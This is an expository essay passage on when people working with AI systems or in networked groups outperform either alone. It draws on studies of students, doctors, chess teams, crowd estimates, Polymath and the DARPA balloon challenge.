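A search engine leaves the reader to combine what they find, but an LLM can do that step too. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested the consequences with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions designed to protect learning. A comparison group practised without either. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grades, and afterwards the students took an exam without AI.

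The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that students with GPT Base did 48% better in the practice sessions than the comparison group, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

These percentages are relative to the comparison group's scores. In an invented example, if that group had averaged 30 out of 100 in practice and 60 in the exam, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 44 and 50, and the GPT Tutor students about 68 and close to 60. GPT Tutor raised practice scores far more than GPT Base did, but in the exam it mostly just avoided GPT Base's drop in scores, with little or no gain over the comparison group. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both groups were learning much faster.

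The comparison group practised for the same amount of time, so the exam gap shows that the GPT Base students learned less, though they may still have known more mathematics than before the sessions. The study doesn't show that adults lose skills they already have, or that the gap would last for years. The model it used is now old, but a more accurate one would give students even less reason to do the work themselves.

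Some newer work also suggests that students use AI to skip the effort that leads to learning. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, as part of growing evidence for this. Rismanchian, one of the paper's researchers, worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science, but this is a guess, because the paper did not settle the question for those subjects. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* found no such harm in the adults it studied. The two results are compatible, because students who skip practice miss what it was supposed to teach them, while adults who do a set of tasks more quickly have little to unlearn.

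### When reliable access is enough

One reply is that if people will always have the tool, what they can do without it hardly matters, and an exam that takes it away tests a situation they will seldom face. Some philosophers go further and use reliable access as one criterion for whether a tool is part of someone's mind. The reply seems right for phone numbers and the capitals of distant countries. A person who looks these up loses a few seconds each time and can put the effort of memorising them into something else.

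The non-experts who took GPQA had reliable web access for every question and spent half an hour on each, yet they got only about half as many right as the specialists. They lacked the knowledge they needed to use the web well. In Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani similarly warns that people who rely on LLMs as a crutch may never build the basic skills they need to use them effectively. Her students had missed practice, which takes weeks to make up, rather than lost facts they could look up again.

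Access can also be less reliable than it looks. An outage is easy to notice, but a page may change or drop in the search rankings without the reader knowing. Remembering where they found something is then no longer enough to find it again.

With an LLM, the reply also depends on how often the model is right and how easily the user can check. On questions like those in GPQA Diamond, a non-expert who accepts every answer from a model that scores 96% will be wrong 4% of the time, and would probably do worse by overruling it. On questions about recent events, someone who accepted every answer from GPT-5.4 would be wrong more than half the time. The model's stated confidence may give users little warning of errors. In the Korean test, GPT-5.5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points.

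The user then needs another way to check the answer. An obscure fact may be simple to check, because anyone can open the page and read it, but checking a proof or a diagnosis takes much of the same knowledge as producing one. A student who let the model do the practice problems can still look up a forgotten formula, but will struggle to tell whether the model used the right one.

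## When one person works with an AI system

Someone who asks an AI system a question has to decide whether to accept its answer. A person and an AI with complementary strengths can outperform the AI alone, but only if the person gets enough of these decisions right.

### What it takes to beat the AI

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the person and the AI both get the same 50 right, only the person gets another 12 right, only the AI gets another 15 right, and both miss the remaining 23. The person scores 62 and the AI scores 65. Someone who always picked the right answer when either of them had it would score 77, 12 points more than the AI.

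The pair's score depends on the 27 questions that only one of them gets right. If the person chose between the two answers by tossing a coin, the pair would get 13.5 of these right on average and score 63.5, which beats the person but not the AI. If the person always accepted the AI's answer, the pair would get 15 right and match the AI's score of 65. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the person chooses the right answer to at least 16 of the 27.

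More generally, if only the person is right on *p* questions and only the AI on *a*, the pair beats the AI when the person settles more than *a*/(*p* + *a*) of these questions correctly. Here that is 15/27, or about 56%. A better AI raises this threshold and leaves less to gain. Suppose a newer model gets 90 questions right, including all but two of the person's 62. Choosing perfectly between their answers would give a score of only 92, and the person would have to settle more than 30 of 32 questions correctly to improve on the model. Wrongly overruling the model on two questions would cancel the gain from rightly overruling it on the two that only the person got right.

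How much a pair could gain depends on how far their mistakes overlap, which their separate scores don't show. If the person who scores 62 and the AI that scores 65 made unrelated mistakes, both would be right on about 40 questions, and a perfect chooser would score about 87. If the AI correctly answered every question the person did, a perfect chooser would score 65, the same as the AI. The figure of 77 assumes that the person and the AI tend to get the same questions wrong.

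Real collaboration may not follow this arithmetic. Through conversation, the person and the AI system may reach a right answer that neither had at first, or the person may abandon a right answer that both had. They may also give two different wrong answers, in which case choosing between them doesn't help.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when a statistical method, rather than a person, combines judgments that people and AI systems have made independently. People and AI systems therefore make different mistakes, at least on the tasks in those studies. Synergy is much less common when a person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it.

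### The average result

The best evidence on such pairs comes from two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate studies: the 2024 study by Vaccaro and colleagues and its successor, *AutoAnalysis*. Vaccaro's team searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored the person, the AI and the pair separately. Of 5,126 papers, 74 met their criteria.

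*AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. In the run of 26 October 2026, the agents went through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. Each paper had to report how people performed alone and with AI, but did not have to report how the AI performed alone.

| | 2024 study | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
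|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Comparisons with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Comparisons with the better of the two | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |
| Augmentation (Hedges' g, 95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (Hedges' g, 95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

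The two sets of experiments hardly overlap, yet both show augmentation without synergy, so the pattern isn't limited to the older kind of AI.

The differences between the columns are weak evidence about whether collaboration is getting worse, because the intervals overlap and the two studies had different entry requirements. The later synergy figure also shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 without the eight outliers among the 54 experiments, though it remains clearly below zero.

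These averages combine two very different results in the 2024 study. When the person was the stronger partner, the pair beat both partners by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the pair beat the person by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. In the first case, people must have done more than average their own judgment with the AI's, because an average can never beat the better of the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people judge the AI's advice better on tasks where they are stronger than the AI. That may be true, but a similar split would appear even if people judged disagreements equally well in both situations, because a stronger AI makes "always accept the AI's answer" a harder rule to beat. The same person could therefore raise a weak AI's score and lower a strong one's.

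The kind of task also mattered. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 study involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and in those the pair scored 0.27 below the better partner. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the pair scored 0.19 above the better partner. Only 34 comparisons involved creative tasks, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

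Creative work may suit pairs because it is easier to divide. Someone who wants a picture can decide what it should show and leave the routine detail to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments in the 2024 study assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to support any conclusion.

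In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments in which the person and the AI divided the work showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) than those in which they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and about one test in 20 will give a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone. Experiments with divided work may also have used different tasks or more skilled participants. Dividing the work is promising, but researchers still need to test it by assigning some pairs to divide a task and others to do it together.

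The automation also adds some uncertainty. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second AI model from a different company repeat a sample of the decisions. Its decisions matched 90% of those made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers. It also checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This makes copying errors less of a concern, but two AI models could misread an experimental design in the same way.

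Even if the agents had made no mistakes, the results could be biased in two other ways. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, so the true average gain may be below 0.53. Researchers may also be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well. If so, the 54 experiments that tested an AI alone would make synergy look rarer than it is across all the ways people use AI.

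### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

In the 100-question example, the person should keep their own answer on 12 questions and switch to the AI's on 15. A person relies on the AI too much when they accept wrong advice and too little when they reject right advice, and the same person can make both mistakes in one session.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human expertise, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers planted the wrong suggestions, so the experiment shows how much harm an error can do but not how often a real system would cause it. Even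 so, the wrong suggestions misled specialists who could see the images and could have reached the right answer alone.

Better AI can make people less careful. In a 2022 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters given a higher-quality AI were less careful when reading job applications, and performed worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. The arithmetic of disagreements doesn't account for this effect, because it holds the person's knowledge and effort constant regardless of the AI.

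People also have trouble telling which tasks an AI can do. In a later study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some management consultants access to an LLM. On tasks within its abilities, these consultants completed 12.2% more work and were 25.1% faster than consultants without it. On a task chosen to lie just outside its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct. That task presumably didn't look much harder to them than the others. People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether AI is helping. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

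Radiologists in another 2023 experiment, by Agarwal and colleagues, made the opposite mistake. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgments, although both were based on the same patient. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

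A person can avoid both kinds of mistake only by learning when the AI is reliable, and most experiments give people little chance to learn this. Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that studies typically had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 trials. Only ten of the 74 included feedback on which answers were right.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
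|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The table gives estimated synergy as Hedges' g, with 95% intervals. Explanations seem to help when people can find out whether the AI was right, and may do harm when they cannot. People who never see the correct answer find a fluent justification for a wrong one persuasive. This difference might explain why the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect of explanations. *AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation when the AI gave explanations, but people who follow a good AI more often will show augmentation even if they have not learned to spot its mistakes.

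The evidence for feedback is weak. Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and no study assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so something else about the studies may account for the difference. Berger and colleagues say experiments are needed to show cause and effect.

They also examined three studies that reported results trial by trial. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had useful signals about its accuracy. A person who learns to follow the AI stops losing points by wrongly overruling it, but this can only bring the pair level with the AI. To do better, the person also has to learn which of the AI's answers to reject, and a very accurate AI provides few examples to learn from. Someone working with a system that is wrong 4% of the time will see about one mistake in 25 cases, and only if somebody tells them the right answers.

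### Doctors with an LLM

These problems also arise in skilled professions such as medicine. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

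The cases came from real patients and were unpublished, so they could not have been in the model's training data. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with an interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As far as the surviving transcripts show, all the doctors who had access to GPT-4 used it.

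Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may not have known how to prompt the model well. The researchers had refined their own prompt through repeated testing before running GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote theirs as they went along. The doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may have contributed too, because doctors spent about nine minutes on a case and earned many of their points by typing out findings, which an LLM can do thoroughly in seconds.

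The result prompted several attempts to design a better way for people and AI to work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested two ways for doctors to use a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% and 82% with the two methods, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%.

The most informative later trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), tested where correct answers were being lost. It gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Doctors in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could change their answers. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

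| Trial | Doctors without the LLM | Doctors with the LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (custom GPT-4) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, doctors were initially wrong in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right. After seeing its suggestion, they corrected 85 and left 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, they changed only one to follow a wrong suggestion. Wrongly rejecting advice therefore caused far more errors than wrongly accepting it. The opposite happened to the radiologists given planted errors. Training that only warned the doctors not to trust AI would probably have lowered their scores.

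The doctors in the AI group got 25.4% right before seeing the AI's suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew they would get help, or they may have been weaker or had harder cases. Either way, their improvement from 25.4% to 57.5% overstates the benefit. The 20-point difference between the groups is the fairer estimate because the researchers assigned doctors to them at random.

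Even that may overstate the AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had no other resources, while those in Goh's trial could use Google. The two trials also differed in their model, cases, scoring and way of presenting the advice, so we can't tell which difference explains why one found a gain of two points and the other a gain of 20.

Written cases also give the AI an advantage it might not have in a clinic, because somebody has already interviewed and examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided which findings to include. Goh and colleagues warned against taking their result as a reason to let LLMs diagnose patients without a doctor.

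*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested AI suggestions given to doctors during simulated appointments, which are closer to real practice than written cases. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the suggestions and 65% without them. This suggests that AI can help doctors outside written cases too, but not that a doctor with AI does better than the AI alone.

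### Human and computer chess teams

Teams of a person and a computer have a longer history in chess than in medicine. When Vinge proposed letting them play in tournaments, chess programs could already beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better".

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess. Each player could consult a computer, and the six-game match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He attributed the closer result to the machines, which he said had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

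A few games between two players can't establish that, but it fits a pattern in other work. Margondai and colleagues report that AI assistance has often helped novices most, with gains of roughly 30% or more for inexperienced customer-support staff. A tool narrows the gap between the best people and the rest when it supplies the skill that separates them. The match did not show whether either team would have beaten its own computer playing alone.

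A "freestyle" chess tournament held by the website Playchess.com in 2005 came closer to testing Vinge's idea. Any combination of people and computers could enter. Some grandmasters took part with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Kasparov later wrote that they had won by skillfully directing their programs to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that weak players using computers with a good procedure could beat both a powerful computer alone and a strong player using a computer with a worse procedure.

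This is encouraging evidence for synergy at the time, but it was not an experiment. The organisers did not assign procedures to teams at random, and tournament winners have usually had some luck. The amateurs also had several computers, so part of their advantage over a single program may have come from comparing programs with each other, which a machine could learn to do. Still, the result makes sense if the amateurs could judge when to disagree with the programs. Chess programs in 2005 had recognisable weaknesses, and a patient amateur could learn when to distrust them without being able to find better moves unaided.

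Chess programs have become far stronger since then. In a game at normal speed, even a grandmaster who overrules a current engine will usually choose a worse move. The human contribution was valuable for a while and then mostly disappeared, as Licklider expected of such partnerships in general.

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of still adding something to an engine's play, because players have days to think about a move. The international federation allows them to use engines. A player can choose an opening, decide which lines deserve many hours of computer time, and compare engines that disagree. Players can also watch for fortresses, positions where an engine may show a large advantage for one side even though the other can hold out indefinitely.

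Nearly all games at the top level of correspondence chess now end in draws, which makes the human contribution hard to measure. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, a team that understands the position better than a lone engine will still usually draw with it. A fair trial would give the engine alone the same computing time as the team and start the games from positions that are hard to defend. Without such a trial, the draws show only that whatever people add seldom wins games.

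### Whether other fields will follow chess

The split in the 2024 meta-analysis resembles the history of chess, and suggests that pairs will lose their advantage on more tasks as AI systems overtake people. But the meta-analysis compared different tasks at about the same time, rather than following any one task as the AI improved. Chess is also unusually favourable to machines because the rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play millions of games to learn which moves win.

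The case for lasting complementarity is strongest when the person has information that the AI lacks. A doctor may notice that a patient is frightened, or know that he never takes his tablets. Even a more capable model will lack this information unless someone provides it, so its mistakes will continue to differ from the doctor's. In the 100-question example, there would always be some questions that only the person gets right.

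This advantage may shrink. The doctor can type the observation into the system, making it available to the AI too. Cameras, sensors and shared records will supply more such information automatically. The person then mainly helps by gathering information for the AI, which is useful but different from overruling its conclusion. The advantage will last longest where people don't realise that a detail matters, or can't easily put what they know into words.

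King (2026) makes a similar case for science in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. He has built robots that plan and carry out their own experiments, and he expects AI to automate much of scientific work. But he thinks human scientists are still superior in physical grounding, flexibility, tacit understanding of experiments, and identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. This is an experienced researcher's judgment, and he does not support it by comparing people, AI systems and human-AI pairs on the same scientific problems.

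Lists of what people do better than AI have become outdated. Margondai and colleagues list long projects, new kinds of problem, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and physical action, but they admit that several of these gaps narrowed or closed while they were writing. Such a list describes what the machines of one period could not do, and people could have made a similar list for chess in 2005.

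Evidence from medicine somewhat supports the view that realistic work is harder for AI to take over than tests. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine, in which the LLMs outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies will have used models now out of date, so the 33% is probably too low for current systems. The effect of realism may last longer, because much of a real job never appears in a written case.

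Another argument is that people decide what counts as a good result. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, but there is no agreed way to score a patient's choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Being better at medicine does not enable an AI to correct the patient's preference. The same goes for a family planning a house or a researcher deciding which question is worth ten years of work. An AI can point out consequences and may predict people's choices well, but the choices are still theirs. This gives people a lasting role in setting the goal, as Ashby's design did, but it does not show that they will improve the answer once they have set it.

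Some mistakes also matter much more than others. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 cases right, and one of its five errors does as much harm as 50 ordinary ones. If an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, the AI's errors add up to 54. A reviewer who prevents the most harmful error but introduces six ordinary ones lowers accuracy to 90%, but also lowers the harm to ten units. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare disasters, even when the AI is better on average. Such a reviewer would have counted as a failure in most of the experiments in their meta-analysis.

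The argument depends on the reviewer noticing the rare error, and the radiologists who followed planted suggestions show how easily a person can miss one. The same argument supports having people check AI outputs for safety. Researchers can test whether it holds in a given field by planting serious errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

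## When many people and machines are linked by a network

A network can link one person to thousands of others, each with their own knowledge and computer. Michael Nielsen expected computers to help most in such networks, because people put their thoughts into symbols to share them, which gives software more to work with. His examples in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence* included Linux, Wikipedia and a chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against a team whose moves anyone on the Internet could vote on.

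In 1993, Vinge similarly thought that computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity if the people running them had not had help from the "group mind" of USENET, a worldwide set of online discussion groups. He also wanted software that would act as rules of order for a team, keeping its members on the subject and separating their expertise from their egos.

Nielsen's argument explains why software can help a group, but not how much. LLMs have also weakened his contrast between groups and individuals. Someone who types a half-formed idea into an LLM has put it into symbols too, so software can now work on one person's thinking before anybody else sees it. A network still adds other people, who may know something that neither the person nor the model does.

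### What a group gains by averaging

The gain is easiest to calculate when a group estimates a number and takes the average. Suppose each of *n* people makes an error with variance *s*², so that a typical error is about *s*, and the errors of any two people have correlation *c*. The variance of the average is then

*s*²[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*].

The variance of the sum of the *n* errors contains *n* terms of *s*², one for each person, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *cs*², one for each ordered pair of people. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the formula. As the group grows, the second part of the formula shrinks towards zero but the first part stays at *c*.

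| Members | Typical error if *c* = 0 | Typical error if *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 *s* | 1.00 *s* |
| 10 | 0.32 *s* | 0.61 *s* |
| 100 | 0.10 *s* | 0.55 *s* |
| 1,000 | 0.03 *s* | 0.55 *s* |

If their errors are unrelated, 100 people together are ten times as accurate as one person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are not quite twice as accurate, and adding another 900 people makes almost no difference. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives that number as *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*c*], where *n* is the number of sources and *c* is the correlation between their errors. It never exceeds 1/*c*, so at a correlation of 0.3, both 100 people and a million people are equivalent to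 about 3.3 independent people.

Errors are correlated when people rely on the same information or reason in the same way. Two people who read the same wrong figure in a newspaper will make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't correct it. The formula also assumes that people are as likely to guess too high as too low. If everybody tends to guess 20% too low, the average will be about 20% too low however many people contribute.

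A group can therefore gain more from a member whose errors differ from the others' than from a more accurate member whose errors are similar. Suppose a person whose estimates have a typical error of 1 can add one of two partners. The first is equally accurate, but their errors correlate at 0.8 with the person's own. The second has a typical error of 1.3, uncorrelated with the person's. Averaging estimates with the first partner gives a typical error of 0.95, while averaging with the second gives 0.82. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that members' judgments should ideally be negatively correlated, so that when one guesses too high another tends to guess too low.

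Davis-Stober and colleagues called a crowd wise if the expected squared error of its combined estimate is no larger than that of a member drawn at random, where the draw may favour skilled members. This resembles augmentation more than synergy, since the crowd doesn't have to beat its best member. But they found that a weighted average is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, unless the group can identify that member with certainty.

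Voting works differently from averaging. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members either all copy one shared answer or all vote independently. If they copy with probability 0.3 and each member is right 60% of the time, the majority of a very large group will be right about 88% of the time, because the majority is nearly always right when members vote independently. The correlation between members' votes is also 0.3, but voting improves accuracy much more than the formula for averages would suggest.

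Voting helps much less when most members share the same misconception. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave legal questions to 15 LLMs. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

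### Seeing other people's answers

A network can also make people's answers more alike by showing them each other's. Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing tested this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts such as crime figures five times in a row, and some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a crowd can perform worse when its members see each other's predictions.

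People's guesses can move closer together without making the average less accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 150 and 170, an average of 140. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 120, 145 and 155, and the average is still 140. But if the person who guessed 100 is sure of it and doesn't move, the average falls to about 133, which is closer to the right answer.

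In a 2017 experiment with 1,360 people, Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that seeing others' estimates made the average more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, because the people with the best estimates revised them least. In networks where one person was connected to everybody, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

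Both experiments found a loss of variety, but their results differed on what happens to the average. Becker's result depends on accurate people being more stubborn than inaccurate ones. That is a reasonable assumption when people can partly work out the number, but it is less likely to hold when a popular myth makes inaccurate people confident.

### Getting a problem to the right person

Averaging treats every member alike, but most hard problems require finding the few people in the network who have the relevant knowledge and combining their contributions. Two well-documented attempts at this are Kasparov's game against the World in 1999 and the Polymath project in mathematics in 2009.

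Microsoft hosted the chess game, with one move every 24 hours. Four teenage coaches recommended moves for the World, which played whichever move received the most votes. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that three million people visited the site and about 5,000 voted on each move. Of those voters, 90 to 95% saw only the coaches' recommendations. The rest used an online forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

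Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, made more use of the forum than any other coach. Richard Bean, who kept an archive of the game, wrote that she put in far more effort than the other three. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, she built a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. The tree combined ideas from the forum with those of strong players she corresponded with. People could see which moves others had already refuted and spend their time on the rest. The World played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

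The World team lost to Kasparov after 62 moves, but he said he had spent more energy on this game than on any other in his career. Anatoly Karpov, another former champion, had easily beaten an earlier World team that lacked this kind of coordination. The two games differed in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that coordination helped.

The voting system was a weak point. At move 51 an inferior move narrowly won, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, until a team member showed he could cast 5% of the votes by himself. At move 58 an email delay kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. Later analysis suggests the World had already turned a drawn position into a losing one at move 54.

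It is hard to say how much the crowd contributed. Kasparov said he had really been playing Krush's management company, Smart Chess, while Krush said her recommendations drew on many other people's ideas. A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought two or three strong players analysing together would have done as well, because with a day per move anyone can look up openings and try out moves on a real board, which cancels much of Kasparov's advantage. Both sides also used chess programs. Settling the question would have taken two more games of the same kind, one with Krush alone and one with Krush and a handful of analysts.

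Polymath began in January 2009, when the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to prove a theorem together in the comments. The theorem is, roughly, that on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions, a player working alone can't place Xs for long without completing a line. Mathematicians had known since 1991 that it was true, but their proof used advanced tools from other fields, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) reports that he announced a solution within six weeks. The successful approach was almost totally different from the one he had proposed, according to Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration*.

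Gowers said the network had helped when one participant, Randall McCutcheon, made useful comments in the language of ergodic theory, which Gowers understood only a little. Terence Tao, who knew both men's fields, translated them. Gowers also noticed that an approach that looks promising to one expert may look obviously hopeless to another, so public discussion can save weeks of wasted work. Tao expected less benefit for famous conjectures, where experts already know all the dead ends.

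Gowers had wanted to know whether mathematics could be "massively" collaborative, and the result disappointed him in this respect. Twenty-seven people took part, and six professional mathematicians did most of the work. The blog post *Polymath* (2009) quotes him as saying that the contributors had settled down to a handful, all of whom he knew personally. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) also found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential.

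In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared Polymath projects with discussions of Mathematical Olympiad problems run in the same way. The research discussions were more dominated by a few people than the Olympiad ones were. This makes sense if a research problem requires knowledge that few people have. If so, a larger network helps mainly because it is more likely to include them.

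Large groups also have to spend more time keeping up with each other. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 100 people can form 4,950. The Polymath discussion came to 170,000 words, according to the Mathematical Association of America (2009). A newcomer reading 200 words a minute would have needed about 14 hours to get through it, and people read mathematics more slowly than that. Gowers suggested that next time the group should write up its useful insights on a wiki before starting each new thread. Krush's tree had served the same purpose for the chess players. Such summaries let a newcomer contribute without reading everything, but the group then depends on the judgment of whoever writes them.

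### Recruiting people to search

In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed locations across the United States and offered a prize to the first team to find them all. A senior intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from MIT found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, as its members describe in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010).

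The problem here was to have somebody near each balloon who knew whom to tell. The MIT team offered up to $4,000 per balloon, and paid people for recruiting as well as for searching:

- the person who found the balloon got $2,000;
- whoever had recruited the finder got $1,000;
- whoever had recruited that person got $500, and so on, halving each time.

The payments for a balloon could never total more than $4,000, however long the chain. The finder's share didn't depend on the chain's length, so people had no reason to hide who had recruited them. Recruiting a friend could earn someone money without reducing their own reward for finding a balloon, so they had a reason to tell as many friends as possible.

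The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. Each recruit brought in 0.8 others on average, so a chain would usually die out after a few steps. The total was large because 845 people or groups started their own chains, one of which grew to 602 people. An earlier newsletter campaign that also rewarded recommendations had produced only 0.26 new sign-ups per person.

A finder can exploit the scheme by signing up under a false name, using it to recruit a second name, and reporting the balloon under the second. The finder then collects both the $2,000 for finding the balloon and the $1,000 for recruiting its finder. With enough false names, the finder can take nearly all of the $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had succeeded, perhaps because the contest ended so quickly.

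People sent in false sightings, which the team filtered out by inspecting photographs and checking whether a sender's Internet address matched the reported location (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020, *Impossible by Conventional Means*). A member of the winning balloon team later led the top crowdsourcing team in DARPA's 2011 challenge to reassemble shredded documents, but that team failed to finish, partly because saboteurs repeatedly undid other people's work.

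A bad contribution can do more damage to the shared puzzle than to the balloon search. A false balloon report wastes some time but leaves the true reports intact, whereas a misplaced shred can mislead everyone who builds on it. Moving a piece also takes far less effort than working out where it belongs.

The balloon result is also weak evidence that MIT won because of its payment scheme. Only 50 to 100 of the roughly 4,000 teams were serious, and MIT's name may also have attracted recruits. No single person could have done the search, but each searcher only had to recognise a red balloon, so the network helped people see more without improving how well they thought.

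### Whether groups have a general ability

Krush's team played chess and Gowers's team proved theorems, and it is not obvious that either would have been good at the other's task. Among individuals, those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a single general factor, which IQ tests try to measure.

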